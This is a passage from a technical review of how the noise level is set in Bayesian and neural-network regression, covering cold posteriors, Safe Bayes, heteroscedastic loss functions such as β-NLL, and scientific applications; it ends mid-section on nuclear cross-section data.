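In *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) varied the assumed noise and kept the rest of the model correct. They drew a function from a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel, measured it at 100 random inputs, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. They made exact predictions with the same kernel, assuming a noise standard deviation of 1, 0.1 or 0.01, and computed the log density of test data at a range of temperatures. The best temperature was below 1 when they assumed too much noise, 1 when they assumed the right amount, and above 1 when they assumed too little.

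In their version of tempering, T multiplies the whole predictive variance, including the noise in the new measurement, and leaves the mean unchanged. Let s² be the predictive variance at T = 1, and m the actual mean squared error of the forecasts. If s² is the same at every input, the average negative log density is

½ log(Ts²) + m/(2Ts²) + constant

which is lowest at T = m/s². A correct model has m = s² on average, so its best temperature is 1.

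Suppose, as a simplified case, that the function has a prior variance of 1 and we have one reading, taken at the input where we want to predict. With an assumed noise variance of 1, the prediction is half the reading. The model expects an average squared error of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, but if the true noise variance is 0.01, the actual average is only 0.26.

| Assumed noise s.d. (true value 0.1) | Best T with one reading | Best T with 100 readings |
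|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.175 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 |

When the assumed noise is too large, the best temperature T depends on how many readings lie near the new input, so a single T for a whole data set is a compromise between regions with many readings and regions with few.

Cooling also cannot correct the centre of the forecast. For the building, the prior mean is 500 kilowatts and the prior standard deviation is 100. If the true noise standard deviation is 10 kilowatts and the model assumes 100, a reading of 700 gives a forecast of 600 at every posterior temperature. With the correct β, the forecast would be 698.

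Adlam and colleagues point out that their tempering is equivalent to multiplying both the kernel and the noise variance by T. The cold posterior described earlier does not scale the assumed noise variance of the new measurement. In the one-reading case, its predictive variance would be 0.5T + 1, which stays above 1 however low T is, although the squared error averages 0.26. This kind of cooling can therefore correct only part of an overestimated noise variance.

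### The dispute over cold posteriors in deep networks

Adlam and colleagues were responding to *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020), which reported that cooling substantially improved the predictions of two deep networks. Both networks were classifiers. One sorted CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes, and the other judged whether film reviews were favourable. For the photographs, accuracy and log-likelihood were clearly better at temperatures below 0.1. Even at T = 0.0001, the averaged networks did better than both the ordinary posterior and a single conventionally trained network. For the reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

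Wenzel and colleagues used a simulation to check whether their sampler was at fault. They generated data from the prior of small networks with one to three layers of ten hidden units, so that T = 1 had to be best on average. Their sampler and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo both predicted best at T = 1. The test would probably have revealed a serious fault in the sampler, though it covered only very small networks. With the real photographs, changing the variance of the Gaussian prior did not remove the effect. They concluded that the prior was probably involved but might not be the only cause.

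The regression experiment by Adlam and colleagues shows that overestimating the noise is enough to make a cold posterior predict better, even with the right kernel and exact inference. It does not show that this happened in the deep networks. For classification they argued, as Kapoor and colleagues later did, that the label noise in the usual model can be too high. In one two-class model, the prior probability that two labels for the same input would differ was 2%, and cooling to T = 0.01 reduced it to about 0.4%. They also found the cold posterior effect in a Gaussian process classifier trained on 45,000 of the CIFAR-10 photographs. They proposed overestimated noise as a partial explanation of the effect.

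*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and got better results at T = 1 than ordinary training or ensembles on the same two tasks. It identified data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images, such as flipped or cropped ones) as the key factor in the cold posterior effect, which disappeared without it. Kapoor and colleagues showed that augmentation softens the likelihood, so the model assumes more label noise than there is. They then used a likelihood with an explicit setting for label noise and, at T = 1 with augmentation, matched or exceeded the performance of cold posteriors.

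Another proposed explanation is the way the collections were curated. If a collection keeps only the images on which H people agree, each label counts as H agreeing labels, and the likelihood should be raised to the power H. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this argument to Aitchison, who also found that tempering helps less when the labels contain errors. But according to *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022), curation explains only part of the effect, and the conditions that produce the effect have been hard to identify. The effect on the film reviews is especially hard to explain by augmentation, because Wenzel and colleagues used none there. The 2021 study found good predictions at T = 1 with the same kind of network, so differences in sampling or other settings may be responsible.

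Little of this carries over directly to regression. For example, there is no obvious way to augment the weather readings for MacKay's building as one can augment photographs by flipping them. If a regression network predicts best at a posterior temperature below 1, β may be too low, which is easy to check, but a poor prior or an approximate posterior that is too wide can have the same effect.

### Half the readings without noise

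In the experiment of Adlam and colleagues, the noise was constant and only its assumed size was wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated a case in which no single variance is right. They tossed a fair coin for each reading. On heads, every input and the target were exactly zero. On tails, they drew 50 inputs from standard Gaussians and set the target to

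y = 0.1(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) + ε

where ε had a variance of 1/20. The model assumed constant noise of unknown variance and averaged over linear regressions with between 0 and 50 of the inputs. The best distribution available to it used the four relevant inputs and a noise variance of 1/40, the average of 0 and 1/20.

Although the zero readings lie exactly on the true function, standard Bayesian averaging put most of its weight on regressions with many irrelevant inputs. Up to about 100 readings, its expected squared error was about three times that of the best model, and it also predicted smaller errors than it made. In a control experiment with no forced zeros and a noise variance of 1/40 everywhere, the same method did very well.

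This happens because uncertainty about the function can take the place of input-dependent noise, which the model lacks. The zero readings make a small noise variance more probable, and extra coefficients then help to fit the noisy readings. Many different sets of coefficients do this about equally well. Their functions nearly agree when all inputs are zero and disagree elsewhere, so averaging over them gives a predictive distribution that is narrow at zero and wide at the noisy readings. With 50 inputs, a posterior variance of 0.001 for each coefficient gives the function a variance of about 0.05 at a typical noisy reading, which equals the true noise variance there.

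This average is a good predictive distribution for new targets. After about 90 readings, its log density exceeded the best constant-noise model's by a margin that would have a probability below e⁻³⁰ if the model and prior were correct. Its mean forecast is worse, however, because the coefficients have fitted noise. A benchmark that scored only the log-likelihood would therefore not reveal this failure.

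Grünwald and van Ommen repaired the forecast by giving the likelihood less weight, here called tempering with T above 1. Their method, Safe Bayes, goes through the readings in order. For each candidate T, it forms the posterior from the earlier readings, draws weight vectors from it, and averages the log density of the next reading under each draw. It chooses the T with the highest total. Each draw has constant noise, so disagreement between draws does not improve the score. In a related example with polynomials and 100 readings, the method chose a T of about 2.5.

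The repaired forecasts needed about twice as many readings as the control to reach the same error, as expected when half the readings carry little information. When the model was correct, Safe Bayes did slightly worse than standard averaging. Some more familiar ways of choosing the weight of the data failed. Grünwald and van Ommen maximised the evidence to choose the strength of weight decay in a version of the model that always used all 50 inputs, and the forecasts were still poor. Cross-validation worked with the squared error but failed with the log density, which favoured the overfitted average here, although it is the right score for checking β when the model is correct.

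They also changed the experiment in many ways to find out when the failure appears.

| Change to the experiment | Effect on the failure |
|---|---|
| Constant noise in the data | disappears |
| 100 candidate inputs instead of 50 | lasts until much larger samples |
| Many more readings | the forecasts slowly recover |
| Easy readings scattered slightly around zero | weaker |
| Uniform or polynomial inputs | remains |
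| Noise variance fixed well above 1/40 (model averaging) | largely disappears |
| A standard prior that depends on the submodel (model averaging) | small, but returns with more easy readings |

So the failure occurs only with noise that varies greatly across inputs, a model far more flexible than the true function requires, and too few readings for that flexibility. Grünwald and van Ommen expect that with unlimited candidate inputs the forecasts would never recover, but they extrapolate this from the simulations and have no proof for regression. They call their data "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave this way. A building whose load is steady at night and erratic by day would have a milder form of the same pattern, and letting the variance depend on the input would address it more directly than tempering.

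A best temperature above 1 does not by itself show that the noise model is wrong, because a wrong prior can also produce one. In the version with all 50 inputs, Safe Bayes beat standard Bayesian prediction even when the noise was constant, but the true coefficients had a variance about 1,000 times smaller than under the prior. When Grünwald and van Ommen drew the coefficients from the prior as a control, standard prediction did at least as well as Safe Bayes.

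### Heavy-tailed noise in a search for a maximum

Laplace noise did little harm to the predicted curve in Lampinen and Vehtari's simulation. *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors* (Li and Luo, 2026) tested Gaussian models with several other kinds of noise, but it used Gaussian processes rather than a neural network, and the task was Bayesian optimisation. This method searches for the maximum of an unknown function by fitting a model to the readings so far and using it to choose the next input. Li and Luo tempered the likelihood whenever the model's past errors had been larger than it predicted.

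The study used 61 test problems with known functions and five random starts for each. The noise always had a standard deviation of 2, but its shape varied. The table gives the number of problems on which the tempered search came closer to the true maximum than the untempered one, followed by the number on which it did worse. Each column is for a different rule for choosing the next input, based on the probability of an improvement, the expected improvement or the expected squared improvement.

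| Noise | Probability | Expected | Expected squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 31–25 | 39–17 | 28–28 |
| Gaussian, one in ten errors from a five times wider distribution | 35–25 | 37–22 | 34–24 |
| Larger near the maximum | 25–33 | 36–18 | 31–26 |
| Student's t, 4 degrees of freedom | 31–26 | 28–31 | 31–27 |

The results for Student's t noise are about what chance would produce. The largest gain came with Gaussian noise, where the noise model was right, so tempering was probably correcting some other source of overconfidence. The search is a likely source, since it concentrates readings in a few places and repeatedly refits the kernel to them. Li and Luo conclude that tempering does not replace a heavy-tailed likelihood. Their scores measure the success of the search but not whether the intervals had the right coverage.

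They also ran a smaller test with Student's t noise on a one-dimensional curve. Under the probability rule, strong tempering gave the highest observed value at every number of degrees of freedom. This is weak evidence because the observed values include the noise, so a high value can come from a large positive error as well as from a good input. The true maximum of the curve is about 0.93, but the winning values were all above 0.98, and one run under the expected-improvement rule recorded 1.35.

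### Learned noise and miscalibrated intervals in brain imaging

Knowing the noise level does not guarantee good intervals. Huseynov, Orabe and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty calibration in Bayesian M/EEG source imaging*, simulated locating electrical activity in the brain from magnetic sensors outside the head. Their model is linear, with the unknown currents in the role of the weights, so this study does not use a neural network regressor either. The main experiments used 204 sensors to estimate two current components at each of 1,284 locations, only five of which were active.

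Huseynov and colleagues set the noise variance to its true value, to an estimate from the quiet period before the simulated activity began, or to a value learned together with the prior variances by maximising the evidence. All three choices gave similar reconstructions and uncertainties. The researchers suggest this may be partly because the estimated and learned variances were close to the true one.

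The regions that should have contained the true currents with a stated probability were still miscalibrated. One method gives all locations a prior with a single shared variance. Its stated and actual coverage differed by an average of 28.5 percentage points across the stated levels in the median simulation. Most of the regions were too wide. The prior is a more likely cause than the noise, because more than 99% of the locations were silent and a shared variance cannot describe both silent and active locations. A second method, which learns a separate variance for each of many overlapping brain patches, had smaller errors in both directions.

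Huseynov and colleagues then recalibrated the regions using further simulations. If regions labelled 60% contain the truth 90% of the time, the procedure uses the 60% region as the 90% region. With ten extra simulations for each head, run under the same conditions as the test, the median error of the shared-variance method fell from 28.5 points to 2.9. With simulations from other heads and mixed noise levels and numbers of active locations, it fell to 5.2, and some regions became too narrow. Nobody knows the true currents in a real patient, so how well the recalibration works depends on how closely the simulations resemble that patient's brain and recording.

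## Benchmark tests of noise levels that vary with the input

Suppose the noise in a building's load has a standard deviation of 10 kilowatts at night and 50 by day, with equal numbers of readings from each. A model with constant noise would estimate a standard deviation of about 36. Its 90% intervals would contain practically all of the night readings but only 76% of the day readings. The overall share would be 88%, which looks close to the intended 90%. *Variational Variance* (2020) describes constant noise as an assumption that people often make for convenience, not because they know how the data arose.

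### A second output for the variance

The usual remedy is a network with two outputs, f(x) for the mean and σ²(x) for the noise variance. The second output takes the place of 1/β, and a function such as log(1 + eᶻ) keeps it positive. Each target now has the density N(y | f(x), σ²(x)), whose negative logarithm is

½·log σ²(x) + (y − f(x))²/(2σ²(x)) + ½·log 2π

The last term is constant, so training minimises the sum of the first two over all readings. If σ² is the same everywhere, the best f is again the least-squares fit. If σ² varies, the first term penalises large variances and the second penalises errors that are large compared with the predicted variance. In the example above, knowing both noise levels raises the log density by an average of about 0.48 per reading.

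The two outputs can come from separate networks or share most of their layers. *Heteroscedastic Neural Networks for Path Loss Prediction with Link-Specific Uncertainty* (2025) compared these designs for predicting how much a radio signal weakens on its way to a receiver. The average validation loss was 3.37 for shared layers, 3.41 for partly shared ones and 3.46 for separate networks. The separate networks also varied about ten times as much between runs.

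### How training can go wrong

The loss for one reading has the gradients

with respect to f: (f − y)/σ²

with respect to σ²: (σ² − (y − f)²)/(2σ⁴)

The second gradient is zero when the predicted variance equals the squared error. Over many similar inputs, the variance output therefore approaches the average squared error of the predicted mean.

Dividing by σ² in the first gradient helps if σ² is the true noise variance. Suppose two readings of the same quantity have noise standard deviations of 10 and 50. Their plain average has a standard deviation of 25, but weighting each reading by its inverse variance reduces this to 9.8. A network given the noise levels should therefore learn the mean more accurately.

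A large error raises the predicted variance whether it comes from noise or from a poor fit, and this slows learning where the mean most needs to improve. If two readings have errors of 100 and 5 kilowatts, and the predicted standard deviations have adjusted to match, the gradients for the mean have sizes 100/100² = 0.01 and 5/5² = 0.2. The badly fitted reading then has a twentieth of the other's influence, whereas under squared error it would have twenty times as much.

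An overfitted mean causes the opposite problem. If f passes exactly through a reading, the error term vanishes and leaves ½·log σ², which falls without limit as the variance approaches zero. The gradient with respect to σ² is then 1/(2σ²), so training pushes the variance down harder as it shrinks. With constant noise, the variance collapses this way only if the network fits every reading exactly, but when the noise varies with the input, fitting one reading exactly is enough. If the predicted standard deviation falls to 0.1 kilowatts and the prediction misses a new reading by 20 kilowatts, the error term for that reading adds 20,000 to the loss.

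Penalties on the weights can prevent the collapse, but Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression*, proved that both the mean and the variance need one. If only the mean has a penalty, it can still pass through one reading with a finite penalty, and the variance can shrink to zero there. If only changes in the variance are penalized, the mean can pass through every reading while the variance shrinks everywhere at once.

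Wong-Toi and colleagues varied the total strength of the two penalties and how they divided it between the mean and the variance. The predicted mean followed the noise when its penalty was too weak. When the penalty was too strong, the mean flattened out and the variance output included the real pattern as if it were noise. The useful settings formed a fairly narrow region between these extremes, with some sharp boundaries. Repeated runs differed substantially.

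### A sine wave after ten million updates

The first clear demonstration that this loss can ruin the mean came from Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*. They generated data from

y = 0.4·sin(2πx) + noise

where the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 everywhere. Networks trained with squared error learned the curve in about 100,000 updates. With the Gaussian loss, the networks still fitted part of it badly after ten million. In shorter runs of two million updates with various optimiser settings, the typical error never fell below 0.1. A flat line at zero would have an error of 0.28.

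The correct curve has a higher likelihood than the poor fit, so the problem is in the training, not the probability model. The network first learned roughly the best straight line, with a variance that matched the large errors around it. It then began to fit the curve from one end. The predicted variance fell there, which gave those readings more weight. The effective weight of readings in the unfitted region eventually dropped to about a hundredth of what it would have been under squared error. The network's internal features also remained nearly linear in that region, which made the bend harder to learn.

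The noise was constant, so the correct variance was the same at every input. The experiment shows how badly the method can fail, but not how often it fails this badly on real data. In a wider search, larger networks and higher learning rates tended to do better, but most settings still gave poor fits.

### Changing the gradients

Seitzer and colleagues proposed a modified loss called β-NLL, where NLL stands for negative log-likelihood. Its β is an exponent between 0 and 1 and has nothing to do with the precision β, so the formulas here call it b. The method multiplies each reading's loss by σ²ᵇ but treats this factor as a constant when computing gradients. The gradient for the mean becomes

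(f − y)/σ²⁻²ᵇ

With b = 0 this is the ordinary Gaussian loss, and with b = 1 the gradient for the mean is the same as under squared error. The table applies this loss to the two earlier readings.

| b | Error of 100, predicted s.d. 100 | Error of 5, predicted s.d. 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 100 | 5 |

Seitzer and colleagues recommend b = 0.5 as a compromise. Models trained with this setting fitted the sine wave easily. In a simulated task where a robot arm picks up and places an object, the setting reduced the error in predicting the object's motion from 0.00163 to 0.00096 and raised the log-likelihood from 18.7 to 24.7. In a simpler simulated task with a sliding object, the ordinary loss gave little weight to a group of difficult readings that recorded the most important physical interactions.

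Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022) propose a second method in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*. They call a model faithful if adding a variance output does not make its mean less accurate. To ensure this, they train the mean with the squared-error gradient and stop the variance output from changing any shared layers. Given the same starting weights and random choices, the mean then receives exactly the same updates as in a network without a variance output, so adding the variance output cannot make the mean more or less accurate.

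The faithful model can still estimate the variance poorly. On the Boston housing data, its average log-likelihood was −17.4, compared with −0.97 for a model that assumed a variance of 1. Its shared layers may also lack the information needed to predict the variance, because they are trained only to predict the mean.

The third approach changes what the network outputs. Immer, Palumbo and colleagues, in *Effective Bayesian Heteroscedastic Regression with Deep Neural Networks*, use the natural parameters of the Gaussian,

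η₁ = f/σ² and η₂ = −1/(2σ²)

The gradient of the loss with respect to η₁ is f − y, with no division by the variance. With respect to η₂ it is σ² + f² − y². The loss is convex in η₁ and η₂ together, so for a single reading there are no poor local minima in these two numbers. It is not convex in the weights of a deep network, so training can still get stuck. With η₂ held fixed, a step in η₁ changes f by σ² times as much, so the mean moves faster where the predicted variance is large, whereas with the ordinary loss it moves more slowly there.

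### A Bayesian version

Immer and colleagues argue that the main problem is poor regularisation. They give each layer its own prior precision and, as in MacKay's method, choose these precisions during training by maximising an approximation to the evidence. This avoids a search over penalties on validation data, which would be impractical with one penalty per layer. The predictive variance is the Laplace approximation's variance for the function plus the predicted noise variance σ²(x*). This closed form holds σ² at its trained value, so it omits uncertainty about the noise level.

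The method was tested on eight tabular data sets from the public UCI repository. On the yacht data, the ordinary loss with penalties chosen by grid search had a log-likelihood of −0.60. Choosing the penalties by the evidence and including both variance terms raised it to −0.05. Without the variance term for uncertainty about the function, it was −1.27, so that term made much of the difference.

They also built an image task with a known noise level. The network receives an image of a rotated handwritten digit and must predict the angle, but the target includes noise whose standard deviation runs from 1 degree for the digit 0 to 100 degrees for the digit 9. The network needs to recognise the digit only to predict the variance, because the mean depends only on the angle. A simple classifier using the last layer of the faithful network identified the digit 51% of the time, about the same as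 for a network trained with constant noise, compared with 72% for β-NLL at b = 0.5 and 77% for the Bayesian method. Blocking the variance gradient had kept this extra information about the digit out of the shared layers.

The faithful method did even worse on a version with pictures of clothing, where its typical error was 51.8 degrees, compared with 18.7 for the constant-noise model. The angles are uniform between −90 and 90, so always predicting zero would give an error of 52. This result does not contradict the guarantee, which compares networks with the same penalties. Immer and colleagues chose the faithful model's penalty by grid search and the constant-noise model's penalty using the evidence. The grid search may have selected a penalty that made the predicted mean nearly constant.

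### Fitting the variance after training

Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, separated the two tasks entirely. Their method, published in March 2026, has three steps.

1. Train a network on the mean alone, with squared error, and then freeze it.
2. Take the internal representation at each layer, meaning the list of numbers that the layer passes on, and fit a simple variance model to it using held-out readings.
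3. Average the resulting Gaussian densities, which all have the same mean but different variances.

The frozen mean was not fitted to the held-out readings, so its errors on them are realistic in size and the variance does not collapse. Each variance model is a weighted sum passed through a function that keeps the output positive.

The largest comparison used QM9, a data set of small molecules with ten properties to predict, split into 110,000 molecules for training, 10,000 held out and 10,381 for testing. The other tasks were predicting Californian house prices, the year of a song and a person's age from a photograph. The baselines were constant noise, the ordinary Gaussian loss, natural parameters, β-NLL and faithful training. To make the comparison fair, Jordahn and colleagues multiplied each baseline's variances by a constant fitted to the same held-out data. The table gives the average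 negative log-likelihood (lower is better).

| Method | Molecular energy U₀ | Polarisability | Age | House prices | Song year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant noise | −2.85 | −0.41 | 3.43 | 0.66 | 3.60 |
| Ordinary Gaussian loss | −2.93 | −1.36 | 3.37 | 0.55 | 3.38 |
| Natural parameters | −2.98 | −1.29 | 3.41 | 0.60 | 3.38 |
| β-NLL, tuned | −2.86 | −1.40 | 3.32 | 0.43 | 3.35 |
| Faithful | −2.32 | −0.67 | 3.60 | 0.49 | 3.38 |
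| Variance fitted afterwards | −3.46 | −1.04 | 3.25 | 0.52 | 3.36 |

Fitting the variance afterwards gave the best score on nine of the ten molecular properties and on age, while β-NLL did best on the other three tasks. On one of the energy properties, fitting the variance afterwards beat the baselines with only 200 held-out molecules. It also worked on two large chemistry models trained on 100 million molecules, which would be too expensive to retrain with a variance output. For UMA, one of these two models, the score improved from 0.29 with constant noise to −1.36.

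The study reproduced the collapse of the variance. Rescaling by a single constant improved the score of networks trained with the ordinary loss on U₀ from 28.5 to −2.93. This corrected most of the problem because the networks often still ranked their predictions correctly by certainty. The collapse was much milder for house prices and song years, probably because training stopped before the networks fitted the data exactly.

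Jordahn and colleagues did not reproduce the harm to the mean. The average absolute error on U₀ was 5.64 with constant noise and 5.89 with the ordinary loss, but the ordinary loss was slightly better on several other properties. They stopped training when the error of the mean was lowest on held-out data. They suggest that other researchers may have used the likelihood to decide when to stop, and the likelihood can get worse while the mean is still improving. This might explain some poor benchmark results, but not the result on the sine wave, where the mean was still wrong after ten million updates.

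A third suspected failure was that the last layer loses information about the variance. Variance models based on that layer alone were usually worse than those based on earlier layers, but a small nonlinear network on the last layer matched them on ten of the 13 targets. In those cases the last layer still contained the information, but a weighted sum could not extract it.

### Harm or benefit to the mean

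Cataldo reported in *HALO* (September 2026) that learning the variance improves point forecasts. Cataldo added a second output to three existing forecasting networks and tested them on electricity prices in five markets. The change lowered error in 28 of the 30 comparisons of mean squared error and mean absolute error. Average squared error fell by 2.6% for TimeXer, 3.7% for CrossLinear and 16.5% for GCGNet.

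The next table lists errors of the predicted mean from several studies. Lower is better, and only numbers in the same row are comparable. The first six rows give the root-mean-square error, the next two the mean absolute error, and the last the mean squared error.

| Task | Source | Constant noise | Ordinary Gaussian loss | β-NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | Seitzer and colleagues | 4.96 | 6.08 | 5.61 |
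| Sliding object | Seitzer and colleagues | 0.0068 | 0.0192 | 0.0064 |
| Naval propulsion | Stirn and colleagues | 0.025 | 0.533 | 0.159 |
| Gene suppression | Stirn and colleagues | 0.279 | 0.285 | 0.272 |
| Rotated digits | Immer and colleagues | 25.6 | 19.0 | 20.7 |
| Rotated clothing | Immer and colleagues | 18.7 | 20.1 | 23.5 |
| Molecular energy U₀ | Jordahn and colleagues | 5.64 | 5.89 | 5.48 |
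| Age | Jordahn and colleagues | 4.88 | 4.86 | 4.87 |
| Electricity prices, TimeXer | Cataldo | 0.312 | not tested | 0.304 |

Cataldo used β-NLL with b = 0.5 for TimeXer and CrossLinear, and Laplace noise for GCGNet, so the improvement is not evidence for the ordinary Gaussian loss, which fails worst elsewhere. Stirn and colleagues acknowledge that β-NLL had also beaten squared error in a few earlier tests, although squared error was best or statistically tied for best on all 12 UCI data sets that Seitzer and colleagues used.

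Cataldo kept the original settings for the constant-noise forecasters and searched for new ones only for the modified versions. This could have favoured the new method, but TimeXer's average squared error was slightly lower without the new search, at 0.302. A more serious limitation is that every result comes from a single training run, so some of the small gains may be due to chance. The German market alone accounts for 58% of GCGNet's improvement, and GCGNet's baseline error there was unusually high.

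Stirn and colleagues added input-dependent noise to images, and their gene-suppression data had real noise that varied with the genetic sequence. In both cases, the ordinary loss still made the mean less accurate. Cataldo suggests that electricity prices have changing volatility for the variance output to learn, but is wrong to suggest that the models in Stirn and colleagues' study had none.

The two gradients offer a better explanation. If the predicted variance mostly reflects noise, the weighting helps, as it did for the rotated digits. If it reflects a part of the function that the network has not yet learned, the weighting hinders the fit of the mean. The results also depend on how the penalties are chosen. On the clothing images, the ordinary loss was worse than constant noise with a penalty chosen by grid search, but slightly better, at 18.3, with one chosen using the evidence. The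 size of the harm also varies between studies of the same data. On the yacht data, training with the ordinary loss gave 29 times the error of training with squared error in the experiments of Stirn and colleagues, but only 1.6 times in those of Seitzer and colleagues.

The loss can also hinder the fit of the mean when targets are rare. In *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026), Zhou, Li and colleagues consider tasks such as estimating age from photographs, where very old people are scarce and errors for them are large. They give more weight to examples with a large predicted variance, particularly when the target is rare. This should help if the difficulty comes from scarcity, but it also gives extra weight to blurred photographs, whose targets are inherently less predictable.

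### What a likelihood score measures

A variance output learns the average squared error, which includes the error of the mean as well as the noise. Suppose the noise variance is 400 and the network's mean is off by 15 kilowatts. The best single variance is then 400 + 15² = 625, more than a third of which comes from the error of the mean. Jordahn and colleagues acknowledge that a network of this kind treats all its remaining error as noise.

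The likelihood of single targets cannot distinguish noise from uncertainty about the function. Suppose model A attributes the variance of 625 entirely to noise, while model B attributes 400 to noise and 225 to uncertainty about the function. Both predict the same distribution for the next reading, so they get the same score. But for the average of 100 new readings under identical conditions, A predicts a standard deviation of 2.5 kilowatts and B predicts about 15. Similarly, the better scores of the Bayesian method of Immer and colleagues support its total predicted variance, but a larger noise term might have raised them just as much.

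A few readings can also dominate the average log-likelihood. In tests by Stirn and colleagues on a carbon nanotube data set, β-NLL with b = 1 had an average log-likelihood of about −98,000, although its mean was nearly as accurate as the best and its calibration error was small. A few predicted variances close to zero would be enough to cause this.

A good score on familiar data does not mean that the predicted variance rises for unfamiliar inputs. Jordahn and colleagues mixed the QM9 test molecules with molecules from another collection and measured how often an unfamiliar molecule had a larger predicted variance than a familiar one. For U₀, this happened 91% of the time with the ordinary loss but only 71% of the time when the variance was fitted afterwards, although the latter method had by far the better likelihood.

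Separating noise from error in the mean takes additional measurements. Stirn and colleagues trained one model on clean images and another on the same images with added noise. The model trained on clean images still predicted some variance, mostly along edges that it reproduced badly. Subtracting its variances from those of the second model recovered the pattern of the added noise. This works only if both models make similar errors in the mean. For the gene-suppression data, the team compared individual repeats of each experiment with the averages of those repeats. Averages still contain some noise, so the subtraction underestimates the noise variance. With three repeats, for example, it would recover only two thirds of it.

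## How the noise level is set in scientific applications

Many scientific data sets have no repeated measurements that could be used to estimate the noise directly. Researchers then take the noise level from published error estimates, the residuals of an earlier fit, or the network's own errors. As with the benchmarks, they mainly check the resulting intervals by counting how many new targets fall inside them.

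### The building in Texas

In the 1993 contest, MacKay set β using the evidence. The typical error for electricity rose from 28.0 kilowatts in the training period to 64.7 in the test period. Overfitting explains little of this increase, because MacKay fitted the networks to a random quarter of the autumn readings and kept the rest for validation.

The autumn errors had heavier tails than a Gaussian. Leaving out the largest tenth of them reduces the typical error from 28.0 to 14.6 kilowatts, whereas the same cut would reduce it only to about 22 if the errors were Gaussian. A Gaussian matched to the ordinary hours would have a standard deviation of about 18 kilowatts, and β would be more than twice as large. If MacKay had kept the outliers he removed by hand, β would have been lower and the forecast for every ordinary hour would have been wider.

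The average shortfall of 50.3 kilowatts in January was too large to come from independent noise. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 28 kilowatts would have averaged within a kilowatt or two of zero over the 1,282 test hours. The function itself had changed because the students were away and the computer science department had gone, and β does not account for such a change because it describes only the scatter around the function.

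A smaller β would not have solved the problem either. With independent noise of 64.7 kilowatts, the total for the 54 days would have a standard deviation of about 2,300 kilowatt-hours, but the building used about 64,000 kilowatt-hours less than forecast. The correlated noise model that MacKay wanted would hardly have helped in the contest, where entrants had to predict the whole period in advance, but it would have greatly improved forecasts updated with each new reading. When the largest tenth of the errors is excluded, the typical error was 71 kilowatts in the first half of the test period and 36 in the second, which fits the students' return.

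New conditions do not always cause such failures. The building's heating water use depended on temperature differently in January than in autumn, and MacKay's networks predicted this difference correctly. Another part of the contest involved predicting sunlight readings at hours from the same 300 days as the training data. There the average error accounted for about 1% of the mean squared error, compared with 60% for electricity.

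The contest did not test error bars because the organisers did not ask for them. With a noise standard deviation of 28 kilowatts, a 90% interval would extend 46 kilowatts either side of the forecast, which is less than the average forecast error.

*Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (November 2026) did test its intervals and found a similar problem. Use of the data centre rose in mid-May, about 61% of the way through the training period. The 90% intervals of a model built from decision trees then contained only 82%, 74% and 63% of the test readings in three forecasting tasks. Correcting the intervals as new readings arrived raised all three figures to between 87% and 88%. The same correction changed a neural network's coverage by less than one percentage point and made its intervals wider.

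### A precision taken from a reference fit

Astronomers can see gamma-ray bursts at much greater distances than supernovae, but must calibrate them before using them to measure distance. *Model-independent calibration of gamma-ray bursts with Bayesian neural networks* (Caterino, Demianski and colleagues, 2026) does this with a network trained on 1,701 light curves from 1,550 supernovae. The network takes the redshift, which measures how much the expansion of the universe has stretched the light, and predicts the distance modulus, a logarithmic measure of distance in magnitudes. The network's distances for the nearer bursts then calibrate a relation between a burst's energy and its spectrum.

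Noise enters this model in two places. The likelihood uses the published covariance matrix of the supernova measurements, which includes errors shared between them, and adds a variance that the network learns for each redshift. The method also estimates uncertainty about the function by making 1,000 predictions, each with random hidden units switched off. The regularisation for this step needs a precision, which Caterino and colleagues set to 34.

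The noise standard deviation was set to 0.17 magnitudes, or about 8% in distance, using the residuals of a fit to the standard cosmological model. Lowering the noise precision (the inverse variance) to values as small as 5, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.45 magnitudes, hardly changed the predictions or calibration scores.

The study was meant to avoid assuming a cosmological model, but the value 34 came from one. If the test gives nearly the same results at 5, the assumption probably has little effect on them through this value.

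But the test does not show that 34 is the right precision, because the data give the same answer at 5 and 34. The tested range also did not include any value above 34. The test provides little evidence about the assumed measurement noise, because the likelihood does not contain this precision. Testing the noise assumption would require changing the covariance matrix or the learned variance.

Tests on held-out supernovae showed that the intervals were too wide. Caterino and colleagues used 15% of the data to fit a single factor for rescaling the uncertainties and another 15% to test the result. Rescaling reduced the average gap between stated and observed probabilities from 9 percentage points to 2. It also reduced the mean predicted variance from 0.264 to 0.126, which means the original standard deviations were about 45% too large. Varying the precision had not revealed this error, because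 the intervals were about equally miscalibrated at every value tried.

The held-out test covers only part of the redshift range in which the researchers use the results. They put the three most distant supernovae, the farthest at a redshift of 2.3, in the training set. The bursts extend to a redshift of 9.4, where there are no supernovae to check the distances against. The researchers also fitted a version of the burst relation that changes with redshift. The coefficient for this change was 0.08, with a 68% interval from −0.52 to 0.65, so the data are consistent with no change but also with a substantial one.

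### Learned noise in nuclear data

When a neutron strikes an atomic nucleus, it can knock out a proton. The cross section measures how likely this is at a given neutron energy. Saha and De (2026), in *Bayesian Learning of (n,p) Reaction Cross Sections with Quantified Uncertainties*, trained a network to correct the cross sections in TENDL-2023, a library based largely on model calculations. The target is

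ln(ENDF cross section) − ln(TENDL cross section)

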